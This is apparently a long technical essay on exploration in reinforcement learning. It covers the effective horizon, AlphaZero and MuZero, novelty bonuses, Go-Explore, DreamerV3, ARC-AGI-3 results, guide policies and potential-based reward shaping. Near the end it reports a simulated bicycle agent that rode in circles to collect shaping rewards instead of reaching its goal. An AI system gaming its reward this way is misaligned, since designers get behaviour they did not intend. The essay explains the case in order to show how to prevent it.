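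3. It averages the reward that each sequence and the random play after it collected.
4. It settles on the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

This takes H rounds, each with A^k · m episodes of H steps. The *effective horizon* combines the two settings in one number,

H_eff = k + log_A(m),

where m is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is the depth that makes the sum smallest. The total cost is then H² · A^(H_eff) steps. The horizon itself appears only as a square, and the exponent is the effective horizon.

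The required m depends on how clearly the best action stands out. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most the largest value of Q · V\*/Δ² along the optimal path. Q is the value of taking an action, then the best k − 1 further actions, then playing randomly. V\* is the best achievable reward from that state, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the next best.

The lock with three buttons and 50 positions shows how much the reward matters:

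- **A reward of 1 for opening the lock.** After a correct first press, random pressing succeeds with probability 3^−49, so Q and Δ are both 3^−49 and V\* is 1. This gives m ≈ 3^49 and an effective horizon of about 50, no shorter than the real one.
- **A reward of 1 for every correct press.** The correct first button always earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns nothing because the lock jams. One episode per button is enough, so k = 1, m = 1 and H_eff = 1. GORP finds the code in 50² × 3 = 7,500 steps, or 150 episodes.
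- **The same rewards, paid at the end.** The agent waits until the episode is over and then receives 1 for each correct press it made before the jam. The totals are the same as before, so GORP makes the same choices and H_eff is still 1.

A delay alone is therefore harmless. The lock with a single reward is hard because almost every random continuation earns the same amount, whether the first press was right or wrong. An older measure, the effective planning window, ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps. Its value is 1 when the rewards come immediately but 50 when they come at the end.

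The effective horizon measures difficulty only for agents that explore at random. An agent that remembers which presses jammed the lock opens it by the 101st attempt, even with the single reward.

In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the agent has three actions. For the first 50 steps, the bound above gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2, and a more careful calculation lowers this to 8.1. GORP then needs at most about 18 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10^25 for 50 steps and three actions. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

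Effective horizons are comparable only between games with the same number of actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is well known for being hard to explore, the bound on the effective horizon for the first six seconds of play is 8.2, almost the same as for Freeway. But Montezuma's Revenge has 18 actions, so the bound on the number of steps needed is about 4 trillion.

### Does the measure predict what agents learn?

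Laidlaw and colleagues compared several estimates of the number of steps needed with PPO's actual results:

| Estimate | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical error (factor) | Success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Directed exploration (S × A × H) | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
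| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's actual results | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The correlations cover only the environments that PPO solved. The last column somewhat overstates predictive accuracy, because it uses whichever cut-off works best on the same data. Predicting success every time would already be right 61% of the time. Still, the effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty about as well as the results of another deep learning algorithm do. For DQN, the effective horizon has a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.15 for the worst-case bound. The bound for directed exploration is closer in size but is little help in predicting which environments are harder, as expected for algorithms that don't explore that way.

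The evidence on shaped rewards, which add hints about progress, is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the mazes and checked whether the effective horizon predicted the change in learning time. They call the predictions accurate, but the correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, where the planning window had a correlation of 0.70. For PPO, the predicted change was typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change would have been off by a factor of 1.3. The test included only mazes that the algorithm solved both with and without hints, so it left out the cases where hints matter most.

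The measure can also take a pretrained policy into account, by letting that policy finish GORP's episodes in place of random play. For tasks with a single reward at a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H_eff ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2H)/p),

where p is the lowest chance of success after an action that keeps the goal within reach. Suppose a pretrained policy presses the correct button on the lock 90% of the time. After a correct first press it opens the lock with probability 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, and the effective horizon falls from about 50 to at most 7.1. The policy doesn't need to be good, only far better than random. In 82 of the Atari and Procgen environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies trained on human play or on other levels, and report that the measure predicted the change in learning time well.

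### When the same action can have different results

GORP memorises one fixed sequence of actions, which is of little use if the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. SQIRL plays random episodes and trains the network to predict how much reward follows each state and action. To look further ahead, it retrains the network k − 1 times to predict the immediate reward plus the best predicted value of the next state. It then fixes the policy for the current step, choosing the action with the highest predicted value in each state, and moves on to the next step.

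At each step, the network needs to be accurate only on the kind of data it was trained on, which neural networks are usually good at. This avoids the difficulty Du and colleagues identified, where it is unclear which states the agent's predictions need to be right on. The number of steps SQIRL needs is again exponential only in an effective horizon, here defined as k + log_A(1/Δ²).

In the experiments, the game had a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the 155 environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function earned at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none where both failed. It also beat both in three of six full-length Atari games and lost to both in two.

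The comparison favours SQIRL in one respect, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and m separately for each environment. They present SQIRL as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical competitor. The results still show that random play often provides enough information to learn from when outcomes are uncertain.

### Longer games and reusable skills

The bounds on the effective horizon often rise steeply with the length of the game. For Pong, the bound is 3.2 at 20 steps, 19.6 at 50 and 70.1 at 100. With six actions, a bound of 70.1 corresponds to about 10^58 steps. The bounds may be this high partly because the definition requires an optimal policy, not just a good one. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared scores on full-length deterministic Atari games of up to 27,000 steps, GORP with a search depth of 1 beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games, and at least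 one of them in three more.

The measure also leaves out generalisation. In the 30-step version of Pong, it predicts about 5 billion steps. GORP took more than 80 million, but PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that a network that has learned to return the ball once can do it again later, while GORP has to learn every step separately. A long effective horizon therefore doesn't prove that deep reinforcement learning will fail.

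Real agents don't start with the uniformly random play that the standard definition assumes, either. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) finds in a simplified model that an untrained network tends to keep moving in one direction, because it responds similarly to similar states. This could make the reward easier or harder to find, depending on where it is.

Karwowski and Douglas discuss a link between the effective horizon and what they call incoherence. A policy is incoherent if it chooses actions as though some other policy would make its later choices, like the runner who avoids the ridge for fear of taking a random turn. They prove that retraining such a policy on its own actions makes it less incoherent and increases its return.

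### Which real tasks have a short effective horizon?

Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for a task such as running a warehouse. But the definition suggests a rough test, which is to check whether an agent that acts at random does noticeably better after one good decision than after a bad one.

Trial and error probably works for controlling a building's heating, because a sensible setting keeps the rooms closer to the right temperature for a while, even if the next few settings are random. It also works for choosing which article to show a reader if the reward is a click, because each choice gets its own result.

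Writing a computer program fails the test if the only reward is for a program that works, because a good first line followed by random characters is as useless as a bad first line. Assembling an engine fails too, since random movements after a correct first step will almost never finish the engine. Early rewards can make the problem worse. If a wrong first press on the lock gave an immediate reward of 3/4, GORP would choose it at every search depth below 50, because even after 49 correct presses a random last press succeeds only a third of the time.

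Rewards can also be common but uninformative. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns to solve multi-step problems and is rewarded only for the final answer. At first it gets long problems right about as often as it would by guessing. These correct answers contain so little information about the individual steps that the policy gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the problem.

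A long task can still have a short effective horizon if informative rewards arrive along the way. If the lock gave a reward after every fifth correct press, H_eff would be at most 5, however many positions it had. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the experience an agent needs must grow exponentially with the effective horizon, whatever algorithm it uses. With three actions, a five-step stretch without a reward has 243 possible action sequences, a 15-step stretch has 14 million, and a 30-step stretch has 200 trillion. An agent that explores at random could therefore learn a task with thousands of steps if informative rewards come about every ten steps, but it would be very unlikely to learn a 30-step task in which only one sequence earns a reward.

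## What have agents achieved without human data?

AlphaZero learned chess starting from random play, even though a chess game gives its only reward at the end, often after more than 80 moves. By the rough test in the previous section, chess looks poorly suited to trial and error. AlphaZero succeeded in large part because it played against itself and used search to choose its moves.

### Self-play and tree search

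A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game. The reward is always −1, so no attempt looks better than any other. Self-play avoids this by matching the agent with an equally weak opponent. Early on, one lucky capture can decide a game, so the first useful lessons are easy to find, and they get harder only as fast as the agent improves.

AlphaZero also gets more out of each game than the final result. Its neural network looks at a position s and outputs a probability p(a | s) for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. A simulation moves down a tree of possible continuations, at each position choosing the move with the highest value of

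Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the average estimate found so far after move a, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the program tries a move more often, like the exploration bonuses for small environments.

Good moves collect most of the visits, so the shares of visits form a better policy, π, than the network's first guess. Training then reduces

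(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a | s),

where z is the actual result of the game (the full formula adds a small penalty on large weights). Suppose the network gives a probability of 5% to a capture that wins a rook, and the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on that capture. The network's target for the move becomes 75%, even if the player goes on to lose. REINFORCE would have made every move of the losing side less likely, including the good capture. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better targets.

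AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without losing any of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so the network's evaluations made up for a much smaller search.

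Those 44 million games contain a few billion positions, while chess has about 10^47 and shogi about 10^71, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Chess evidently has structure that lets a network generalise, although nobody has shown that it meets any of the formal conditions for generalisation.

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to run its simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model instead. MuZero turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and learns to predict how each action would change that state. From each predicted state it estimates the reward, the value and the best moves, which is all the search requires. It doesn't need to predict what the board or screen will look like. The environment still supplies the legal moves in the current position, but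 the search beyond that position uses only the learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in all three board games and set records on Atari games, using 20 billion frames per Atari game.

Later systems needed far less experience. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) cites EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that averaged 194% of the human score on Atari after two hours of play per game. That average covers 26 games and excludes those where rewards are hardest to find.

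One of them is Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero. A learned model can only predict rewards like those the agent has seen. If it has seen none, the search compares thousands of futures that all appear to be worth nothing. Self-play can't help either, because the game has no opponent whose strength could adjust. (Even with an opponent, designers don't always rely on self-play alone: AlphaStar also learned from human games, and OpenAI Five from shaped rewards.)

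### Two ways into Montezuma's Revenge

The player in Montezuma's Revenge explores an underground pyramid full of traps. To earn the first points, it has to climb down ladders, cross a rope, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key, and a single mistake can be fatal. DQN scored zero in 2015 because its random exploration almost never reached the key.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent an extra reward for seeing something new. Since counting visits fails when nearly every screen is new, they used two neural networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the first network's output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus for a screen x is the remaining error:

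bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network has been trained many times on familiar screens, so its error there is small. In a new room the error is large, so the agent earns a bonus for getting there, even if the game gives it no points. The bonus fades as the agent returns to that room, and it has to go further to earn more. The error serves the same purpose as the 1/√n bonus in small environments, but visiting one screen also lowers the bonus for similar screens. The bonus contains no information about where the treasure is, so the training remains reward-only.

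The agent predicts the output of a fixed random network because that output is always the same for the same screen, so the agent can't collect the bonus forever from events that are merely unpredictable. If it were instead rewarded for failing to predict the next screen, it could collect reward endlessly by watching a television that shows random noise.

The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. Training took about 2 billion frames, or a year of continuous play at normal speed. Burda and colleagues used no demonstrations and gave the agent no access to the game's internal state. The agent occasionally finished the first level. Finishing it consistently would take longer-term planning, because the level has six doors but only four keys, and the player must save two keys for the last two doors. An agent that follows novelty tends to use its keys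 on the nearest doors, which also give points right away.

*First return, then explore* (2020) identifies two further weaknesses of novelty bonuses, "detachment" and "derailment". In detachment, an agent may explore part of one corridor, switch to another and later find that the bonus at the start of the first corridor is gone. It then has no reason to go back, although it never reached the end. In derailment, the agent tries to go back but keeps exploring on the way. If a route takes 100 exact steps and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, it completes the route without a random action only 0.6% of the time.

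Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive. As *Go-Explore* (2019) describes, it works in a loop:

1. The agent chooses a "cell" from the archive. A cell stands for a group of similar game states, and the archive also stores a route to it.
2. It returns to the cell without any exploration.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds any new cells it finds to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found a better one.

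On the three-button lock with 50 positions, an agent that always returned to its furthest position and pressed a random button would need three tries per position on average, or 150 in total. Random play from the start would need 3^50. Both methods press buttons at random, but Go-Explore doesn't have to find the earlier correct presses by chance again.

Go-Explore needs a reliable way to return to earlier states. The Atari version restores a saved state of the emulator, a kind of reset that makes some theoretically hard problems easy. The routes it finds are fixed sequences of actions, which would fail if the game behaved slightly differently, so a second phase trains a neural network to play robustly. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) explains that this training starts from the last step of a successful route and moves back step by step to the beginning.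 At each stage, the agent has only a little more to learn before it reaches rewards it can already collect. The routes serve as demonstrations that the agent found itself.

Go-Explore's score depends heavily on how cells are defined. With cells based on tiny greyscale copies of the screen, it averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the designers defined cells by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys it held, the average rose to more than 650,000. These features don't specify where the agent should go, but they do identify which differences are worth exploring, and a person had to understand the game to choose them. I would count the first result as reward-only training with resets and the second as a borderline case.

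### Diamonds in Minecraft

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to get a diamond in Minecraft from scratch, using the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third and then dig deep underground to find a diamond.

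DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own experience. One network compresses each image into a short code, and another predicts the next code from the past codes and the chosen action. Further networks predict the reward and whether the episode will end. The agent then practises inside the model on simulated sequences of about 15 steps, using a value estimate to account for rewards after that, so it can make many simulated attempts for each real one. MuZero's model has to predict only what matters for choosing moves, but DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct the image, so it learns from every frame, even before it has found a reward.

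All the runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. Several other algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

The agents had considerable help, though. The environment gave a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that the agent obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, and tiny rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health. The agent could craft an item with a single action instead of clicking through menus. Blocks also broke much faster than in the normal game, where the player must hold down a key for many steps in a row. A random policy almost never does this.

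DreamerV3 was rewarded for intermediate items such as a wooden stick as well as for the diamond, so the reward was shaped and the training was not reward-only. It used no recordings of human play and still had to discover how to obtain each item. But its exploration was essentially random, with some pressure to keep the policy varied, and the rewarded milestones divided one very long search into 12 shorter ones.

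The same line of research has since turned to human data. Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), first learns a world model and an initial policy from recorded human play, then practises inside the world model. The earlier Minecraft agent VPT also learned its policy from recorded human play.

### Millions of generated tasks

Each of these agents learned one game at a time. To get a more general agent, researchers can train one on a large family of tasks that a program generates. Most of these tasks will be useless for training at any given moment, because the agent either always fails at them or always succeeds.

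The policy gradient explains why tasks of medium difficulty are best for training. If a task consists of one decision and one logistic parameter controls the agent's probability of success, p, then the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 when p is 1/2 but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) use p(1 − p) to measure a task's "learnability" and train agents on the tasks that score highest. Self-play in Go, where the scoring rules out draws, keeps p at 1/2 throughout training.

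A curriculum works only if the easy tasks share something with the hard ones. In a family of three-button locks with 1 to 50 positions, for example, all the codes might begin the same way. An agent that knows the first ten presses would then open the 11-position lock a third of the time, for a learnability of 0.22. Learnability would be 0.004 for the 15-position lock and practically zero for the 50-position lock. An automatic curriculum would choose the 11-position lock, then the 12-position one, and would soon reach the longest. But if every lock had an unrelated code, opening the short ones would teach the agent nothing about the long ones.

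In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) trained agents without human data on a large scale in XLand, a 3D world of simple games such as hide and seek or bringing certain objects together. The agent receives its goal as part of its input. The training system kept only tasks on which the agent beat a comparison policy but did not already score highly. The final agents each trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. They then earned some reward in nearly every new generated task that a person could solve, though that is a much lower standard than playing well.

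AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects combine into a third. It attempted each task several times and kept its memory between attempts. Training maximized its total reward over all the attempts, so it did better by using the first one to learn the rules. After training, its weights stayed fixed, but it improved on new tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. AdA therefore learned directed exploration from reward, without a designer-specified exploration bonus. Its way of exploring suits the kind of rules its designers wrote, and tasks with other kinds of rules may need a different one.

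Later generators cover other kinds of tasks. In *Kinetix* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues trained an agent on random two-dimensional physics puzzles, chosen for their learnability. The agent solved some human-designed puzzles it had never seen. With further training on individual puzzles, it also learned some that an agent trained from scratch failed completely to learn. Training on other tasks gave the agent the start that human data might otherwise have provided.

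| System | Result | Experience | Help besides the task's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Superhuman at chess, shogi and Go | 44 million games (chess) | Rules of the game, used in search |
| MuZero | Superhuman at the same games, records on Atari | 20 billion frames per Atari game | Legal moves in the current position |
| Random Network Distillation | 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge | 2 billion frames | Novelty bonus |
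| Go-Explore | Over 43,000 points in the same game | Billions of frames | Resets to saved states |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | Over 650,000 points | Billions of frames | Resets, plus position, room, level and keys |
| DreamerV3 | Diamonds in Minecraft | 100 million steps | Milestone rewards, simple crafting, faster digging |
| XLand agents | Some reward on nearly all new tasks | 200 billion steps each | Task generator and automatic curriculum |
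| AdA | Adapts to new tasks in a few attempts | Billions of steps | Task generator and automatic curriculum |

Learning algorithms can also come from experience. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes in agents' predictions, actions and rewards and outputs the targets they should learn from. Many agents learned from these targets in different environments, and the researchers adjusted the network to increase the agents' rewards. The resulting rule outperformed all existing ones on Atari, including MuZero's, and beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used to develop it. This result weakens the argument that reward-only training depends on people designing clever algorithms. It helps less with exploration, because the rule works only from the agents' own experience and can't use a reward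 that no agent has found.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games that tests how an agent explores a game it has never seen (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, rules or goal, and the only reward is reaching the next level. The designers aimed for levels that a random policy wins at most once in 10,000 tries, apart from an easy first level. They tested each game on ten members of the public, at least two of whom had to finish it on their first encounter.

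The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. An agent that eventually wins by brute force therefore scores close to zero. Later levels count for more.

At first, agents without pretraining compared well with those built on language models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a competition on three hidden games, which StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58%. Its small neural network started from scratch and learned which actions changed the screen, so it could avoid clicking on things that did nothing. It completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions. The best entry built on a language model scored 8.04% and completed five levels, though in fewer than 12,000 actions.

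Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that explored without any learning. It recorded every screen it had seen and every action it had tried on each, then took the shortest known route to an untried action. Within 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19 levels across six games, compared with nine for random play. In longer runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. It did best where the state space was small and got stuck where it was large, as the bounds for directed exploration predict.

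These methods look much weaker under a tight limit on actions. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) compared agents over their first 1,000 actions in each of the 25 public games of the full benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 100, random play scored 0.045, StochasticGoose 0.099 and a simplified version of the record-keeping program 0.149. The simplified program's score rose to 0.455 when they added a world model that had first learned from recordings of people playing *other* games and kept learning during play. Without those recordings, the same kind of model predicted the effects of a game's rules with 35% accuracy instead of 69%.

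Onoda and colleagues also gave the program a perfect world model, which correctly predicted the result of every action. The score rose only to 1.39, and the program still failed to complete any level in five games. It chose actions for their novelty and had no estimate of the game's goal. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in guessing the goal before reaching it for the first time.

Large pretrained models couldn't do this either when the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, and the best scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of hidden games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation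 of its own and used them to plan. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the notes-only ranking with 81.2%.

The designers of StochasticGoose also switched to a pretrained model. Their team, Tufa Labs, won a mid-competition prize in June 2026 with a 27-billion-parameter language model that writes and runs code to study each game. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the other two prize-winning entries also used pretrained models, and that Tufa Labs credited its progress to better base models and the ability to process images. The team's hand-built tools made its results worse.

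The comparison isn't entirely fair to reward-only training. The agents that started from scratch were small and had no experience before their first move, while a pretrained model starts with an enormous amount. People also designed these games for people, with objects, obstacles and goals that a model trained on human text may find easy to guess. A fairer comparison would use an agent like AdA that had practised on millions of generated puzzle games, but none of the three prize-winners in June took that approach. The language models also went through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their scores don't measure the value of human data alone.

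### What is still missing

No agent trained without human data has come close to the leading models on ARC-AGI-3. No such agent has learned to converse in a human language or write useful software by being rewarded for it. In Minecraft, none has collected a diamond at the game's normal digging speed with the diamond as its only reward. AlphaZero's method produces a superhuman player for each new board game, but what the chess player learns doesn't transfer to Montezuma's Revenge. The XLand and AdA agents carry skills over to new tasks, but only within worlds whose objects, rules and goals come from a generator that people wrote.

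## How do demonstrations and shaped rewards shorten the search?

Someone who knows the 50-press code of the three-button lock can help an agent with a demonstration or a shaped reward. In a demonstration, they enter the first 49 presses and let the agent find the last one, then enter the first 48 and let it find the 49th, and so on. With a shaped reward, they reward the agent for every correct press. Either way, one search among 3^50 codes becomes 50 searches among three buttons.

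### Starting close to the reward

Where an episode starts can matter as much as how the agent explores. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of 50 states that random play takes about 10^15 steps to cross. Until the agent crosses it, the estimated policy gradient is zero. The paper's remedy is to start the agent in states drawn from a *restart distribution* that the designer chooses. If these starting states are spread fairly evenly over the environment, the agent may not need to explore deliberately.

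Suppose each episode on the lock starts at one of the 50 unjammed positions, chosen at random. One episode in 50 starts at the last position, where a random press opens the lock a third of the time. Earlier positions add smaller chances, so random pressing now opens the lock about once in 100 episodes. The agent learns the last press first, which makes the press before it easy to learn, and so on back to the beginning.

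Later work confirmed that policy gradient methods need this kind of help. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that if every episode starts at one end of a chain, the slope of the expected return can be exponentially small in H, and so can many of its higher derivatives. A gradient step would then barely change the policy, even if the slope were known exactly. According to *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), many applied papers assume a diverse set of starting states, although the literature doesn't always highlight this assumption.

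*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a timeline of reduction results, describes Kakade and Langford's result as a reduction of reinforcement learning to regression, given an oracle for the optimal state distribution. The oracle shows how often the best policy visits each state, and with that information the rest of the problem can be solved by regression.

### A guide that hands over control

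A designer usually can't place a real robot in whatever state they like, but a fairly competent policy can take it there. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a guide policy acts for the first h steps of each episode, then the agent's own policy takes over. At first, h is close to the length of the whole task, and it falls whenever the agent does well enough, until the agent acts alone. The guide can come from demonstrations, earlier training or a handwritten program.

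They set two theorems side by side. The first is the familiar result that an ε-greedy agent whose estimates start at zero needs exponentially many episodes on a combination lock. The second theorem says that the same kind of agent needs only polynomially many episodes if it has a guide that satisfies

P(the best policy is in state s at step h) ≤ C · P(the guide is in state s at step h)

for every state and step. (If values and policies depend only on certain features of the state, the guide only has to cover those features.) The agent then gets within ε of the best return after on the order of C³H⁷SA/ε³ episodes.

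This condition restricts which positions the guide reaches, not which buttons it presses there. A guide that always enters the first 49 presses correctly and then gets the last one wrong never opens the lock, but it is ideal by this condition, with C = 1. A guide that always makes a mistake at the 30th press never reaches any later position, so C is infinite. The agent would have to find the last 21 presses by itself, which takes about 10 billion random attempts.

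A guide that presses the correct button 90% of the time falls in between. It reaches the last position in about 0.6% of episodes, which gives C ≈ 175. An agent that works backwards from that position, trying random buttons, finds the whole code in about 5,200 episodes on average. The general bound is far looser, at about 10^20 episodes for ε = 0.5, ignoring constants, even if S counts only the two states possible at each step.

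A bound that is polynomial in C can still grow exponentially with the horizon, because C can. On a lock with 200 positions, the same 90% guide would reach the last position only once in 1.3 billion episodes. A guide for a longer task has to make fewer mistakes per step, or recover from them.

Uchendu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that sees through a camera and earns a reward only when it lifts an object. They gave each method the same demonstrations and up to 100,000 steps of practice. The second column shows pure imitation, and the third shows a Q-learning method that had the demonstrations among its training data:

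| Demonstrations | Imitation only | Q-learning with demonstrations | Q-learning with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |

With 20 demonstrations, the guide succeeded less than a fifth of the time, but that was enough for the agent to find rewards and improve. With 200 or more, the guide made little difference on this task. On a harder version, where the arm had to lift one particular object, the guide raised success from 15% to 52% even with 2,000 demonstrations.

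A guide can also be too weak to help. In the largest simulated mazes, every method scored zero when the training data contained 1,000 recorded steps. With 100,000 steps, adding a guide to the strongest existing method raised its score in one of these mazes from 2.6 to 36.3. With a million steps, the method scored almost the same with or without the guide.

Moving the handover steadily back towards the start and choosing its step at random gave similar final results. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the good states may matter more than their order, which fits Kakade and Langford's analysis. Copying a trained policy into the agent is less reliable. In one of their experiments, the copied policy got worse as soon as reinforcement learning began, because the agent's value estimates were still random and led to bad policy updates.

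### Human play in Minecraft and StarCraft

Larger systems have mostly used a simpler method, in which one network first imitates people and then continues with reinforcement learning. Online Minecraft videos show what players did but not which keys they pressed, which makes imitation difficult. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on a small number of recordings that included the key presses, then used it to infer the key presses in a huge number of other videos. A policy then learned to imitate this play, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person.

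Making diamond tools in Minecraft can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. After further reinforcement learning, the pretrained agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, while an agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. Both agents were rewarded for collecting the items needed along the way, so milestone rewards alone were not enough with these game controls. DreamerV3 found diamonds without human data, but it played with simpler crafting and faster digging.

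AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. Imitating human games placed it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against other versions of itself then took it above 99.8%, with a penalty throughout for straying too far from human play. Versions that DeepMind trained without human data were much weaker. Self-play didn't replace human data as it had in chess, even though both games provide an opponent whose strength can adjust.

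Human data gives a network sensible behaviour to start from and also teaches it to recognise what is on the screen. An agent without that data has to learn both, so these comparisons don't show the effect on exploration alone.

### Rewards for progress that cancel out

A shaped reward can speed up learning without demonstrations, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of every lap that led towards the goal.

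Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that measures how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a rider who gets closer to the goal earns the increase in potential and pays it back when riding away, so a full circle earns nothing.

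The same cancellation protects every optimal policy. If an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_H, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(H−1)[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_(H−1))] = γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order as it was. For the same reason, every policy's Q-function changes only to

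Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

which lowers all actions in a state equally. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. For any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment in which it can make a suboptimal policy look best.

On the lock, let Φ be the number of correct presses so far, with Φ = 0 once the lock is jammed or open, and let γ = 1. Each correct press before the last one earns 1, and a wrong press takes away everything the agent has earned. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with estimates of zero and fully updates an estimate after each try. After ten correct presses, a wrong button gets an estimate of −10, so the agent tries a different one next time. The correct button earns 1, so the agent keeps choosing it. On average, the agent opens the lock on about the 52nd attempt. Shaping shortens the search from about A^H attempts to no more than about A × H.

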